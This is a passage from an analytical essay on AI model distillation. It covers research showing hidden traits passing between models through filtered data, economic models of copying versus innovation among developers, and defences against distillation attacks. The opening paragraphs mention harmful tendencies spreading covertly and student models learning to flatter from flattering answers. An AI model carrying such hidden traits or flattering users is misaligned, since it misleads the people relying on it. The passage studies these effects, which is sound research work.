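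Distillation can even pass on traits that are not visible in the data. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) gave a model a liking for owls and had it produce number sequences. They filtered the sequences, then trained another copy of the original model on them alone. That copy named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60 per cent of the time, up from 12 per cent before training. Harmful tendencies spread in the same way.

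This happened when both models started from the same base model, but Cloud and colleagues didn't observe it when the bases differed. The finding is therefore more relevant to a company that distils its own models, or to developers who all build on the same version of Qwen, than to a Chinese company that trains its own base model on Claude's answers. Later work suggests the effect is also fragile. In *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning*, Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues (2025) traced it to a few words or symbols where models with different hidden preferences would have written something different. Small changes such as paraphrasing the prompts were usually enough to suppress it.

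Traits visible in a model's outputs can spread even between models that don't share a base model. A student model trained on thousands of flattering answers will probably learn to flatter, regardless of who built the teacher model.

### Developers who don't just copy

Developers also invent things, and they have reasons to differ from their rivals. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhou, 2026) reports that Chinese laboratories have deliberately taken different paths. Some compete on cost, others on performance, and at least one charges prices similar to those of the leading American companies. Some cut their prices by as much as 99 per cent in six months.

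Such variety is compatible with copying if each approach earns less as more developers adopt it. Suppose the market for the most capable models is worth 60, the market for cheap ones is worth 40, and the developers in each market share its value equally. If everyone enters the first market, the first few to leave for the second earn much more, and others follow them. Payoffs are equal when 60 per cent of developers are in the first market, and copying in proportion to payoffs leads to that mixture. Above that share, developers who copy the leader's position earn less than those in the second market.

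It is harder to explain new work with a pure copying model, because someone has to produce the improvements that others copy. The top scores keep rising, so new strategies must be entering far more often than in models where one strategy takes over before the next arrives. Many copiers also add something of their own. Anysphere, for example, trained Moonshot's model further, and its customers use the result under another name.

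How much of the followers' progress comes from copying remains disputed, and the size of their lag doesn't settle it. If the lag held at its average of seven months and followers did no work of their own, they would have to close a seventh of the gap each month by copying. If they made 80 per cent of the leaders' progress by themselves, they would have to close only one thirty-fifth of it that way.

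Better defences against distillation could provide some evidence of how much followers rely on copying. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence that the company has cut the data distillers obtain from Claude by around 90 to 99 per cent. Suppose similar measures at all the leading companies made copying half as effective. Within a year, a lag of seven months would grow to about 11 if followers relied entirely on copying, but only to about 8 if they made 80 per cent of the leaders' progress on their own. The gap has fluctuated by more than that in the past, so the result would be suggestive at best. It would mean little if followers found another way to copy, or if the scores used to measure the lag were unreliable.
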